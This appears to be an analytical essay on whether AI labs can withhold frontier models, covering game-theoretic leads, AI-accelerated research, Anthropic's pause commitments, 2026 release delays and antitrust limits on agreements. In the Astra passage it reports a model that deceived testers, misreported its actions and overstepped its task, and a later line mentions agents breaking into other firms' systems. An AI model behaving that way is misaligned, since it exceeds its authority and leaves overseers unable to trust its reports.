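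Landolt and colleagues repeated the calculation for four steps between successive models, drawing 150 sets of possible capabilities for each step. In equilibrium, the lab gave defenders early access in 80–95% of the draws. Support for early access was strongest for the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, where the best head start was typically 12 weeks if there was one flaw to fix. Anthropic did give selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla reportedly used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the model's public release.

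The percentages depend on estimates from GPT-5.1, which the researchers asked to play five security experts and turn benchmark results into weekly chances of success. The range of 80–95% reflects how much these simulated experts disagreed, and they could all share the same mistake. The cost of delay is also an assumption, because there is no public data on it. For the Mythos Preview example, though, early access remained the best choice across the range of costs the researchers tried.

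For the question of withholding, a more serious limitation is that the game has only one lab. That lab also cares about the defender's losses as much as the defender does. A lab that cared only about its own sales would release to everyone immediately, because waiting brings it no benefit in this game. If a rival were three months behind, a 24-week head start would probably last only about 13 weeks, since attackers could then use the rival's model. A 12-week head start would just fit within that time. The researchers leave competition between labs to future work.

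### What decides which game the labs are in

The most important quantity is how much business a lab loses by withholding while its rival releases. This loss probably grows with time. Anthropic kept its customers through a weak quarter in 2026, so a short delay might lose a lab few customers, but customers who stay for three months may not stay for a year. A lab's private benefit from withholding can therefore exceed its losses at first, but as the losses grow, the lab can end up in a prisoner's dilemma even if its rival's behaviour doesn't change.

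The lab has to compare that loss with the value of faster research, which rivals and other outsiders can't measure well. This makes cooperation harder, because a lab that sees a competitor withholding a model can't tell whether the competitor is being cautious or using the model to get ahead. The competitor's caution would be a reason for the lab to hold back too if both fear the same danger, but an attempt to get ahead would not.

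Whether labs need punishment or assurance to withhold their models depends on how much a lab's own release would hurt it. That harm includes legal liability, new regulation and attacks on the lab's own systems, and it also matters whether the first release does most of the damage. If a lab would suffer less harm than it gains in sales, it will want to release even when it is certain that its rivals won't. If the harm would outweigh the sales, assurance that its rivals will also withhold may be enough.

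When labs face a prisoner's dilemma, whether repeated interaction can help them cooperate depends on how many are competing and how long they expect the race to last. Two labs that expect to compete for many years have a good reason to protect their cooperation, while five labs that expect one of them to win within a year have very little, even if all five would be better off holding back.

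## How large a lead would let a lab ignore its rivals

A lab can keep most of its customers as long as it sells a model about as good as the best one its rivals sell, and it can hold back anything better. So how much it can hold back depends on how far ahead it is and how much its rivals are holding back.

### The release gap that a lead allows

Suppose we count a model's capability in months of progress, so that a model at level 15 is one month's work better than a model at level 14. Lab A's best model is at level a and its rival B's best is at level b, so A's lead, L, is a − b. B may be holding something back as well. If the best model B sells is r months behind its best internal one, A only has to sell a model at level b − r to match it. A's release gap can then be as large as

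a − (b − r) = L + r

If B sells each model as soon as it is finished, r is zero and A's release gap can equal its lead. The table shows this for a three-month lead when both labs work at the same speed.

| Month | A's best model | B's best model, already on sale | What A has to sell | A's release gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 15 | 12 | 12 | 3 months |
| April | 18 | 15 | 15 | 3 months |
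| July | 21 | 18 | 18 | 3 months |

In April, A has to sell the model it finished in January, or another one as good, and in July it has to sell the one it finished in April. Competition still forces A to release each level of capability, but only three months after A reaches it. A can maintain this delay for as long as its lead lasts.

If B spends two months testing each model before selling it, r is 2 and A can hold back five months of progress. Two labs that are level can each hold back two months. A would need a four-month lead over B to keep every model to itself for six months.

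Matching a rival is less profitable than beating it, because A gives up the months in which it could have sold the best model on the market. Matching is also harder than the table suggests, because models improve in jumps and A doesn't know when B's next one will come out. A needs a finished, tested model ready to sell at short notice, or it will be behind for a few weeks each time B releases one.

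A's research might speed up in return. Suppose selling a weaker model frees enough chips to make A's research 20% faster, while B's speed stays the same. In a year A gains 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 months on B, and its lead grows from 3 months to 5.4.

By keeping its best model to itself, A also loses revenue that would have paid for research, which reduces the gain. If the smaller budget slows A's research by 10%, its speed is 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 times B's, and its lead grows by only about one month a year. If the smaller budget slows A's research by more than a sixth, its lead shrinks, and it would have done better to sell the model.

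### How long leads have lasted

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked first for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it from GPT-4 in February 2024. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

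A model's time at the top isn't the same as its maker's lead. GPT-5.4 Pro led for exactly seven weeks in the spring of 2026, on Epoch AI's scores, and then lost first place to GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI also makes. A better measure of the lead is how long another company took to release something that scored higher. These are four recent cases, calculated from Epoch AI's scores and release dates:

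| Model | Released | Score | Passed by | Weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 153.4 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | 154.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 2026 | 157.9 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 12 |

A lab with leads like these could have held back between three weeks and three and a half months of progress, plus whatever its rivals were holding back. That is enough for a careful round of testing, but not enough to keep its best model to itself for a year.

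Score gaps can also be converted into time. The top score rose by 11.3 points in the 37 weeks from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, or about 0.3 points a week, so a two-point gap between the leading models equals six or seven weeks of progress. By June 2026 the gap was only 0.3 points, or about one week, with GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161.0.

The scores are much less precise than this conversion suggests. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158 to 170, a range equal to about nine months of progress. Some of that uncertainty presumably affects all the top models in the same way, so the differences between them are probably better known than the scores. Still, a gap of one or two points is too small to rely on. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first on its own index in September, ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

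### Why public scores can miss an internal lead

Epoch AI's index compares models that outsiders can test. Its table also lists one unreleased system, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, but without a score. A lab could be far ahead internally and the rankings would not show it.

If lab A follows the strategy in the first example, the two labs will look nearly level to outsiders, because each time B releases a model, A releases one about as good. They would look this way whether A's lead was three months or twelve. The short stays at the top of Epoch AI's index are what a close race would produce, but some could also come from a leader that released only as much as it needed to.

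A lab that sells the best available model may still be behind a rival that hasn't released its own best model. When OpenAI or Anthropic decides how much it can safely hold back, it has to guess how good the other's unreleased models are, and if it guesses wrong, it finds out when the other releases one.

### How much AI speeds up research

If a lab's internal model greatly speeds up its research, even a short lead could soon become a long one. Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work, compared with under 1% in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings (Campbell, September 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

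If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would take 74% of the time and go about 35% faster. The actual speedup could be smaller, because Claude takes time and people have to check its work, or larger, because staff also use Claude for the work they lead themselves.

Anthropic has also estimated the gain in speed directly. In a public report in August, it described the gain as large but less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2x, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found a true figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of Anthropic's own indicators. The public version gave little indication that the gain was so close to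 a doubling.

METR's later estimate, 1.9 times the earlier rate, comes from benchmark scores up to October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. That would mean AI was adding about 70% to the historical speed, far more than the 20% in the earlier example.

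The estimate may be too high because the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and because progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

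Even with an accurate estimate for Anthropic, we wouldn't know whether its lead was growing, because its rivals use AI in their research too. If two labs both double their speed, a lead that used to take the follower three months to close takes only six weeks. If only the leader doubles its speed, its lead grows by a year of ordinary progress in twelve months.

Nobody has published a measurement of how much a lab's best model adds beyond what its rivals can get from their own. The closest evidence is the poll in which Anthropic's staff compared its best internal model with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the results as very weak evidence, since staff answered with little thought and one person's gain isn't the same as the whole company's.

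### Whether a lead can grow by itself

The example in which A gained 2.4 months a year assumed that research never gets harder for the lab in front. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider what happens if it does get harder. In their basic model, better algorithms let a lab build a more capable AI with the same computing power, and that AI helps to find even better algorithms. But each improvement can make the next one harder to find.

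They measure these effects as elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Progress speeds up without any extra people or chips if

s + c × m > 1

Here s is the direct effect of better algorithms on the discovery of new ones, c is the effect of more capable AI on that discovery, and m is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability. If the total is below 1, progress slows as the algorithms improve, unless the lab keeps adding people or chips.

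Whether the total is above or below 1 also determines what happens to a lead. Suppose two labs have the same staff and chips, don't copy each other, and one is ahead. If the total is below 1, the lead shrinks. The leader improves more slowly than the follower because it has already found the easier improvements, and its better AI doesn't help enough to make up for that. If the total is above 1, the lead grows by itself, and a few months could eventually be enough to leave a rival behind for good.

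Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the total passes 1 if each extra point on Epoch AI's index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual figure, based on what AI engineers report, is about 9%. They call the calculation tentative and say the figure has been rising.

These two numbers can be used to redo the earlier example. Suppose that withholding permanently gives a lab 20% more research effort than its rival. At the 15% threshold, a point pays for itself, so 15% more effort is eventually worth about one point and 20% more is worth about 1.2. Those extra points make research 9% more productive each, which adds 60% as much again, and so on:

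1.2 + 0.7 + 0.4 + … = 1.2 / (1 − 0.6) = 3 points

Three points equal about ten weeks of progress at the recent rate. The lab's lead therefore grows by about as much in total as it did in one year of the simple example (2.4 months), and then stops growing. The result changes a great deal as the figure approaches 15%.

| How much each point speeds up research | Eventual gain from 20% more effort | In time |
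|---|---|---|
| 9% | 3 points | 10 weeks |
| 12% | 6 points | 20 weeks |
| 14% | 18 points | over a year |
| 15% or more | No limit in this model | The lead keeps growing |

The lab would take a long time to get the full gain, and the calculation assumes that the percentages stay fixed and that nothing leaks to the rival. Still, it explains why people who agree about today's speed-up can disagree about whether withholding is worthwhile. At 9%, a lab gives up a good deal of revenue for a lead of a few weeks, but near 15%, giving up the same revenue could produce a lead that no rival can close.

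Cunningham and colleagues also give reasons why a lead might stop growing. AI may speed up some parts of the research much more than others. For instance, if the software that runs on a lab's chips already works at half of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. AI may also get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at anything customers pay for. A lab could then be years ahead in AI research and still need to watch what its rivals were selling.

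Revenue matters in their fuller model because a company with better AI earns more and can buy more chips to build even better AI. They think this is obviously happening already. A lab that withholds its best model weakens this loop to strengthen the one that runs through research.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell when a lab had passed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a similar model that AI progress can start to amplify itself before it visibly speeds up, and that progress can be fast without amplifying itself. A doubling of speed at Anthropic is therefore consistent with a total above or below 1.

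### Anthropic's promise to pause if it is far enough ahead

A lead can also give a lab time to be careful. Anthropic once went further and committed to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. This was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

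Anthropic's newer *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes some pauses depend on what competitors do. The company will delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

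A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if AI progress doubles, compared both with what Anthropic would otherwise expect and with its fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. Automation must plausibly have caused much of the increase, and the trend must look likely to speed up further.

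METR's estimate of 1.9 is close to that doubling. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote, in a post that thezvi reproduces, that she thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. ETV Bharat reported that in early November Sam McCandlish promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood under the policy.

Under this clause, Anthropic would pause only if it crossed the threshold and also had clear evidence about its competitors, which keep their best models secret too. As labs withhold more, each can know less about who is ahead, so the clause becomes less likely to apply just as more labs have models worth worrying about.

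Anthropic doesn't say how many months make a lead significant. With a three-month lead, it could stop development for at most three months before a rival working at the same speed caught up. If it considered a lead of less than a month insignificant, it could stop for at most two months and still keep a significant lead. Delaying only the release wouldn't shorten the lead, because research would continue.

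A second clause applies when rivals are close but careful. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that its risks are contained, it will delay its own work until it is at least as safe as they are. If a close competitor is careless, Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing, but doesn't promise to.

### Keeping a better model in reserve

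A lab that has a better model ready can release it whenever a rival launches something good. This might discourage other companies from trying to catch up at all. Suppose a challenger could spend $10 billion on a model slightly better than anything on sale. It would earn $16 billion if the leader had nothing better, but only $4 billion if the leader replied with a model it had been holding back. If the challenger thinks there is a chance q that the leader has such a model, its average profit in billions is

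16(1 − q) + 4q − 10 = 6 − 12q

The challenger loses money on average if q is more than one half, so it does better to stay out. The leader's threat to release is believable because the leader would lose customers if it kept holding its model back after the challenger launched.

A reserve model deters challengers only if they believe it exists, so a lab that wants to deter them has a reason to publicise results from models it doesn't sell. The lab also has to be able to release the model quickly and have enough chips to serve it. A model that failed its safety tests is a poor deterrent because challengers know the lab may not be able to sell it.

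The argument also applies better to newcomers than to the nearest rival. A company that has already signed contracts for its data centres saves little by giving up, so it may as well use them to train its next model. It may also expect the leader's unreleased model to be out of date by the time its own is ready.

A company with another source of income may not be discouraged even before it has spent the money. Suppose the challenger sells advertising, and a good model of its own would add $7 billion to its advertising profits whatever the leader does. Its average profit becomes 13 − 12q, which is positive even if the leader is certain to have a better model. Google and Meta both earn large sums from advertising and can use AI throughout their products. Such a company might also be willing to lose money on its models for years to avoid depending on a competitor for something so important.

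Meta's progress in 2026 fits this description. When it released Muse Spark in April, Epoch AI's scores put the model about 3.3 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, or eleven weeks of progress at the recent pace. Meta kept going, and by September Artificial Analysis ranked it third among labs, behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

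## How rivals responded when a lab held back in 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each voluntarily held back a model in 2026, not counting any delays that governments requested. If competition forces release, a rival should have started selling a model at least as good as the one held back, and the lab that held back should then have released its own sooner than planned. The order of events alone can't show whether competition forced a release, because the big labs release new models so often that one lab's release nearly always follows another's, whatever the reason.

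### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and said it would not go on general sale. Anthropic gave the "large increase in capabilities" as its reason in the system card, its report on testing the model. It was worried mainly about hacking, because the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

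Anthropic gave the model to 11 outside partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Google as one of the partners, so at least one competitor had access despite the restriction, though Google was supposed to use the model for defensive security work.

Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but it also promised up to $100 million in free use. Shared equally among about 50 organisations, that would be roughly $2 million each. The restricted release probably brought in little money at first, because Anthropic was paying for much of the use itself.

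A week later, on 14 April, OpenAI announced that it would offer GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 adapted for security work, only to vetted users. Many people took this as a reply to Anthropic. The Economist's *Release tension* (2026) and *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, both introduced the announcement with the words "Not to be outdone". Schneier was arguing that Mythos Preview was probably not unique.

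OpenAI started its programme for vetted users in February, two months before Anthropic's announcement, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported on 10 April that Anthropic wasn't the only lab considering this kind of release. Anthropic's announcement may have influenced the timing and wording of OpenAI's announcement of its new model, but it can't be why OpenAI started the programme.

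The two restrictions also differed in what they kept from ordinary customers. Anthropic held back its best model, while OpenAI held back only a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less. That version would, for example, check a compiled program for malicious code without its source code. OpenAI had been selling the standard GPT-5.4 to everyone since March, so it gave up hardly any sales.

OpenAI also criticised Anthropic's approach, though not by name. It planned to give thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams access to its cyber tools. In Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin says that "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it expected safeguards like its current ones to be enough for its next, more powerful models. Nine days later, on 23 April, it put GPT-5.5 on general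 sale. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison notes that it also doubled the price for developers, which companies don't usually do when trying to win a competitor's customers.

Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the original announcement and nearly seven weeks after GPT-5.5. The public version, Claude Fable 5, passes some risky requests about hacking and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic offered the organisations that already had Mythos Preview an upgrade to Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions.

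Anthropic released after a rival did, as the view that competition forces release would predict, but it had planned a public release of Mythos before GPT-5.5 came out. *Release tension*, published a week before GPT-5.5, reported that Anthropic meant to curtail the model's hacking abilities when it eventually released Mythos to the public. GPT-5.5 could have affected the date, but it didn't create the plan. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Anthropic's Dianne Penn says the company was deliberately conservative at launch, even though this meant turning away some legitimate security work. If Anthropic was hurrying to catch up with OpenAI, it still kept that precaution.

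It's also unclear whether GPT-5.5 was a serious threat to Anthropic's lead. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* says Fable was so impressive that it made GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 "feel small and dumb", and accepts that Anthropic's caution was justified. That is one writer's impression after limited use, and Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro have almost the same score from Epoch AI. If Stratechery is right, Anthropic's lead was long enough that it was still ahead after waiting nine weeks. If Epoch AI's scores are a better guide, Anthropic lost most of its lead by waiting.

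### What the wait cost Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue grew faster while it was withholding Mythos than afterwards. *The OpenAI–Anthropic Convergent Bets* (Cuofano, 2026) put its revenue in late April at more than $30 billion a year. Its revenue for April to June was more than double the previous quarter's, although general customers could buy Fable 5 only in the last three weeks. Growth was much slower in the next quarter, when they could buy it throughout.

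Anthropic had its fastest quarter of the year so far while withholding Mythos, though it might have grown even faster with Mythos on sale. It also kept releasing other models, including Opus 4.8. A lab with less popular products could have suffered much more from the same delay.

A chip shortage probably reduced the revenue Anthropic lost by delaying the release. In the spring, Anthropic was already limiting how much customers could use Claude at busy times. *Release tension* notes that Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, and infers that it needed far more computing power. If it needed exactly five times as much, chips that could produce five million tokens with Opus 4.6 would produce one million with Mythos Preview, and Anthropic would earn $125 either way. While every chip was busy, sales of Mythos Preview would mostly have replaced other sales.

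The price isn't a reliable measure of how much computing power the model needs, since a lab can also charge more for a model that has no equal. If Mythos needed only three times as much computing power, the same chips would have earned about $208 running it, and waiting would have cost Anthropic money. Mythos might also have attracted customers who then bought Anthropic's other products.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

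By the autumn, labs often announced a model before most people could use it. OpenAI did this on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra. Schoon (2026) described it as a model "that you can't use just yet" in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world's most intelligent and aligned model'*. OpenAI went further with Astra's successor.

On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October and build into ChatGPT and Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking first.

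These faults may be connected to an improvement in GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less prone than earlier models to "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. A persistent model is less useful to customers if it also does things it shouldn't. OpenAI therefore gave up less by shelving this model than it would have by withholding one that worked as intended, and it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

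Two days later, on 30 September, Google introduced its next model, Gemini 4 Argon, but gave it only to governments and trusted partners, including vetted cyber defenders. Digital Trends wrote in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* that "Almost nobody could actually use it." For the next 13 days, OpenAI and Google were both withholding a new frontier model from general customers, although nothing suggests that they had agreed to do so.

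Restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon ended on 13 October, when Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers with a paid subscription could use the model. According to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*, Argon scored the same as GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index and cost 60% as much per task.

Google seems to have taken advantage of OpenAI's difficulties, especially since it charged half price until 30 November and was cheapest during most of the weeks when OpenAI had no new Astra model. If the cost of each task doubled with the price after that date, Argon would cost 20% more than Astra at the October price.

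But Google had other reasons to release Argon quickly. It had dropped an earlier model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, and The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* describes Argon's release as an attempt to regain ground lost to OpenAI and Anthropic. Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds Gemini 4 Argon To AI Mode* reports that Google had promised on 30 September to extend access "as soon as possible", starting with paying customers. Google would have had to prepare the model and write that promise before it could know how long OpenAI would be without a new model.

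OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving its predecessor and five weeks after Argon went on general sale. In between, OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems, then resumed after cutting off the models' internet access. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says OpenAI scrapped the previous version to establish stronger safeguards, which would explain the timing of the replacement. Competition could also explain it, since Anthropic was about to list its shares and OpenAI advertised the new model as better than Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost.

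The effect on OpenAI's customers is hard to see from outside because OpenAI is private and doesn't have to publish quarterly accounts. In November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so investors had not lost confidence in it. But they were judging the whole company and may not have cared much about one shelved update.

Argon is also some evidence against the view that the best model is worth more to a lab if kept private. Google's advertising income should make it one of the labs most able to keep a strong model to itself. Google also says that its teams using Argon in its coding tool submitted over 35% more AI-written code and had to undo nearly a third fewer changes. Even so, within two weeks Google was selling the model at a discount to anyone who would pay. Google may have a better model that it hasn't announced, but the gains from Argon were evidently not enough reason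 to keep Argon private.

### Meta's delay

On 15 September Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had delayed Muse "for several months" to work on safety and security, without first asking other labs to do the same. He argued that labs already have good reasons to be careful, because customers don't want AI agents that disobey them and labs may have to pay for the harm their models cause. ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces his post.

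It isn't clear what Meta delayed. ETV Bharat calls Muse the company's most advanced model, while Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) calls it a personal AI agent, which would make it a product built on a model. Meta uses the name for several things, including a model called Muse Spark that it had released in April. Zuckerberg also gave no dates, so it's impossible to match the delay to anything a competitor did.

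Even with dates, Meta's delay would be poor evidence of how rivals respond. Zuckerberg described it after the fact, and if competitors didn't know about it at the time, they couldn't respond by holding back or by hurrying. A private delay also can't reassure a lab that would hold back if it knew others were doing so. The example does support Zuckerberg's narrower claim that a lab can delay a launch without an agreement, at least if the lab belongs to a company with Meta's income.

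### What the cases have in common

The three cases with usable dates look like this:

| Model held back | From | What a rival released meanwhile | General release of the model or a successor | Time held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | GPT-5.5, 23 April | Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 9 weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Gemini 4 Argon, 13 October | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | 7 weeks |
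| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Too short a period to judge | Gemini 4 Argon, 13 October | 13 days |

In the first two cases, a rival put a new model on general sale while the lab was waiting, and the lab waited at least another five weeks before releasing its own. Anthropic added safeguards to a newer model and OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Astra, rather than rushing out the models they had been worried about. If competition forces labs to release, it evidently takes more than a few weeks to do so, at least for labs that are still selling other strong models.

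Three cases can't rule out much, however. Suppose competition hurried none of these releases and the cases were independent. That result would still be reasonably likely even if competition hurried most releases in general. By the conventional 5% test, it would rule out only the possibility that competition hurries more than 63% of releases, since at that rate three in a row would be unhurried 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

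The cases weren't independent, either. Google's release of Argon ended one case and was the rival's move in another. OpenAI was the rival in the spring and the lab holding back in the autumn, when it was also under pressure because its agents had broken into other companies' systems. All these labs announced what they were doing. A lab that planned to hold back a model but changed its mind because of a competitor would have little reason to tell anyone, so the cases in which competition changed a lab's plans fastest may be missing.

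All of these delays were shorter than three months. They are a fair test of whether a lab can spend a few extra weeks on safety, but they provide almost no evidence of what would happen to a lab that kept its best model to itself for a year.

### Why rivals copied the restriction

By October, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all using much the same system. Ordinary customers could buy a strong model with safeguards, and vetted defenders could get one with fewer limits on hacking. Google reserved a specialised cyber version of Argon for vetted partners even after the general release, and planned to admit hundreds more partners.

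A rival that tried to profit from Anthropic's caution by selling unrestricted hacking abilities to everyone would have gained few customers. Legitimate security companies can usually pass a background check, so they can buy from a lab that requires one. The extra customers would mostly be people who can't pass or don't want to try, including criminals, and the rival might be held responsible for what they did. With so few sales to gain and so much possible damage, a lab has reason to restrict access even if it expects its competitors not to.

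This doesn't apply to a model's other abilities. Millions of people want help with code and documents, and few of them could do much harm with that help. Labs were much less willing to leave those customers to a competitor. OpenAI recommended GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, to most security teams too, and the model refused fewer requests from teams that OpenAI had approved. OpenAI could therefore sell one model to both groups and restrict only the dangerous uses.

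*Release tension* gives three commercial reasons for releasing a model in stages. The first two are the shortage of chips and protection against distillation, which Anthropic had accused three Chinese labs of in February. The third is competition with companies such as Cursor, whose coding tools let customers switch between labs' models. These companies can't easily build a tool around a model they can't use, so some of their customers may move to the lab's own product, such as Claude Code or Codex.

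These reasons fit a full restriction like Anthropic's better than OpenAI's partial one. Outsiders could distill GPT-5.4 and toolmakers could use it all along, so limiting the cyber version to vetted users did little to prevent either. The reasons also became weaker for Anthropic once it released Fable 5, although outsiders still couldn't copy whatever the safeguards blocked. The Economist had no evidence that any of the three reasons decided Anthropic's policy, but it showed that the policy had commercial advantages. Anthropic might have adopted the same policy for those advantages or for its stated reason, which makes the stated reason harder to test.

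Exclusivity was also good publicity. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the first partners, and the board of an Asian bank soon called in its chief executive to ask how their bank could join. Other organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. In early June, Anthropic expanded the programme to more than 200 companies and governments. It was also working on a formal system for deciding who could use its less restricted models. OpenAI already had such a system.

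Schneier thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but objected to a private company deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. A company that Anthropic turned away could apply to OpenAI, which had promised to use objective criteria and to admit far more people. The labs still competed for these customers, partly by making it easier to qualify.

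## Whether rival labs could agree to withhold, and keep to it

OpenAI and Google held back new models at the same time for 13 days, apparently without an agreement, but labs that wanted to do this for longer would probably need one. In the United States, competitors who agree to sell less can owe their customers damages, and in serious cases their managers can go to prison. Even if the labs could agree lawfully, each would be tempted to break the agreement whenever the others couldn't detect it.

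### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Each of these takes at least two parties, so a lab that decides by itself to withhold a model doesn't break section 1. Competitors can make an agreement without signing anything, and a judge or jury can infer one from meetings, messages or public statements if these show a common understanding of what each company would do.

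Companies can lawfully make the same decision if each makes it independently. Competitors often do, because they face similar costs and watch each other closely, and no court could sensibly order a lab to ignore its rivals. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), consumers complained that regional phone companies had all stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court threw out the suit because each company had its own reasons not to expand. One chief executive had said publicly that entering a neighbour's territory might make quick money but wasn't right, and the Court didn't think this suggested a conspiracy.

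To decide whether rivals have an agreement, judges look for behaviour that would make little sense for one firm unless the others were doing the same. If a lab gains more from using a model internally than from selling it, it will withhold the model whatever its rivals do, so two labs withholding at once is no sign of an agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma, where a lab that withholds alone loses money, several labs withholding at once would look more suspicious. They could still be acting lawfully if each withheld only because it expected the others to retaliate against a release.

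Recent cases about pricing software suggest what kinds of information sharing would put labs at antitrust risk. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) describes two federal appeals rulings that depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) covers a ruling in which another appeals court revived claims that also involved common price recommendations. A lab that reads a rival's public announcement does nothing similar, but labs would come much closer if they privately told each other, or a shared adviser, when their next models would be ready. European regulators can go further and act against an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement.

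### What courts condemn outright and what they weigh

The Supreme Court has long held that the Sherman Act bans only unreasonable restraints of trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that judges condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", without examining their effects, including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. Judges assess most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Which approach a court uses usually decides the case, because a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that the court condemns outright.

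An agreement to withhold finished models looks like a restriction on output. Holland & Knight's analysis is about pacing, but withholding may be even easier to challenge, because customers can point to an existing product that the labs have agreed not to sell.

The labs would presumably answer that they were protecting the public. The National Society of Professional Engineers tried a similar defence in the 1970s. It had forbidden its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, and argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument, holding that a company can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable.

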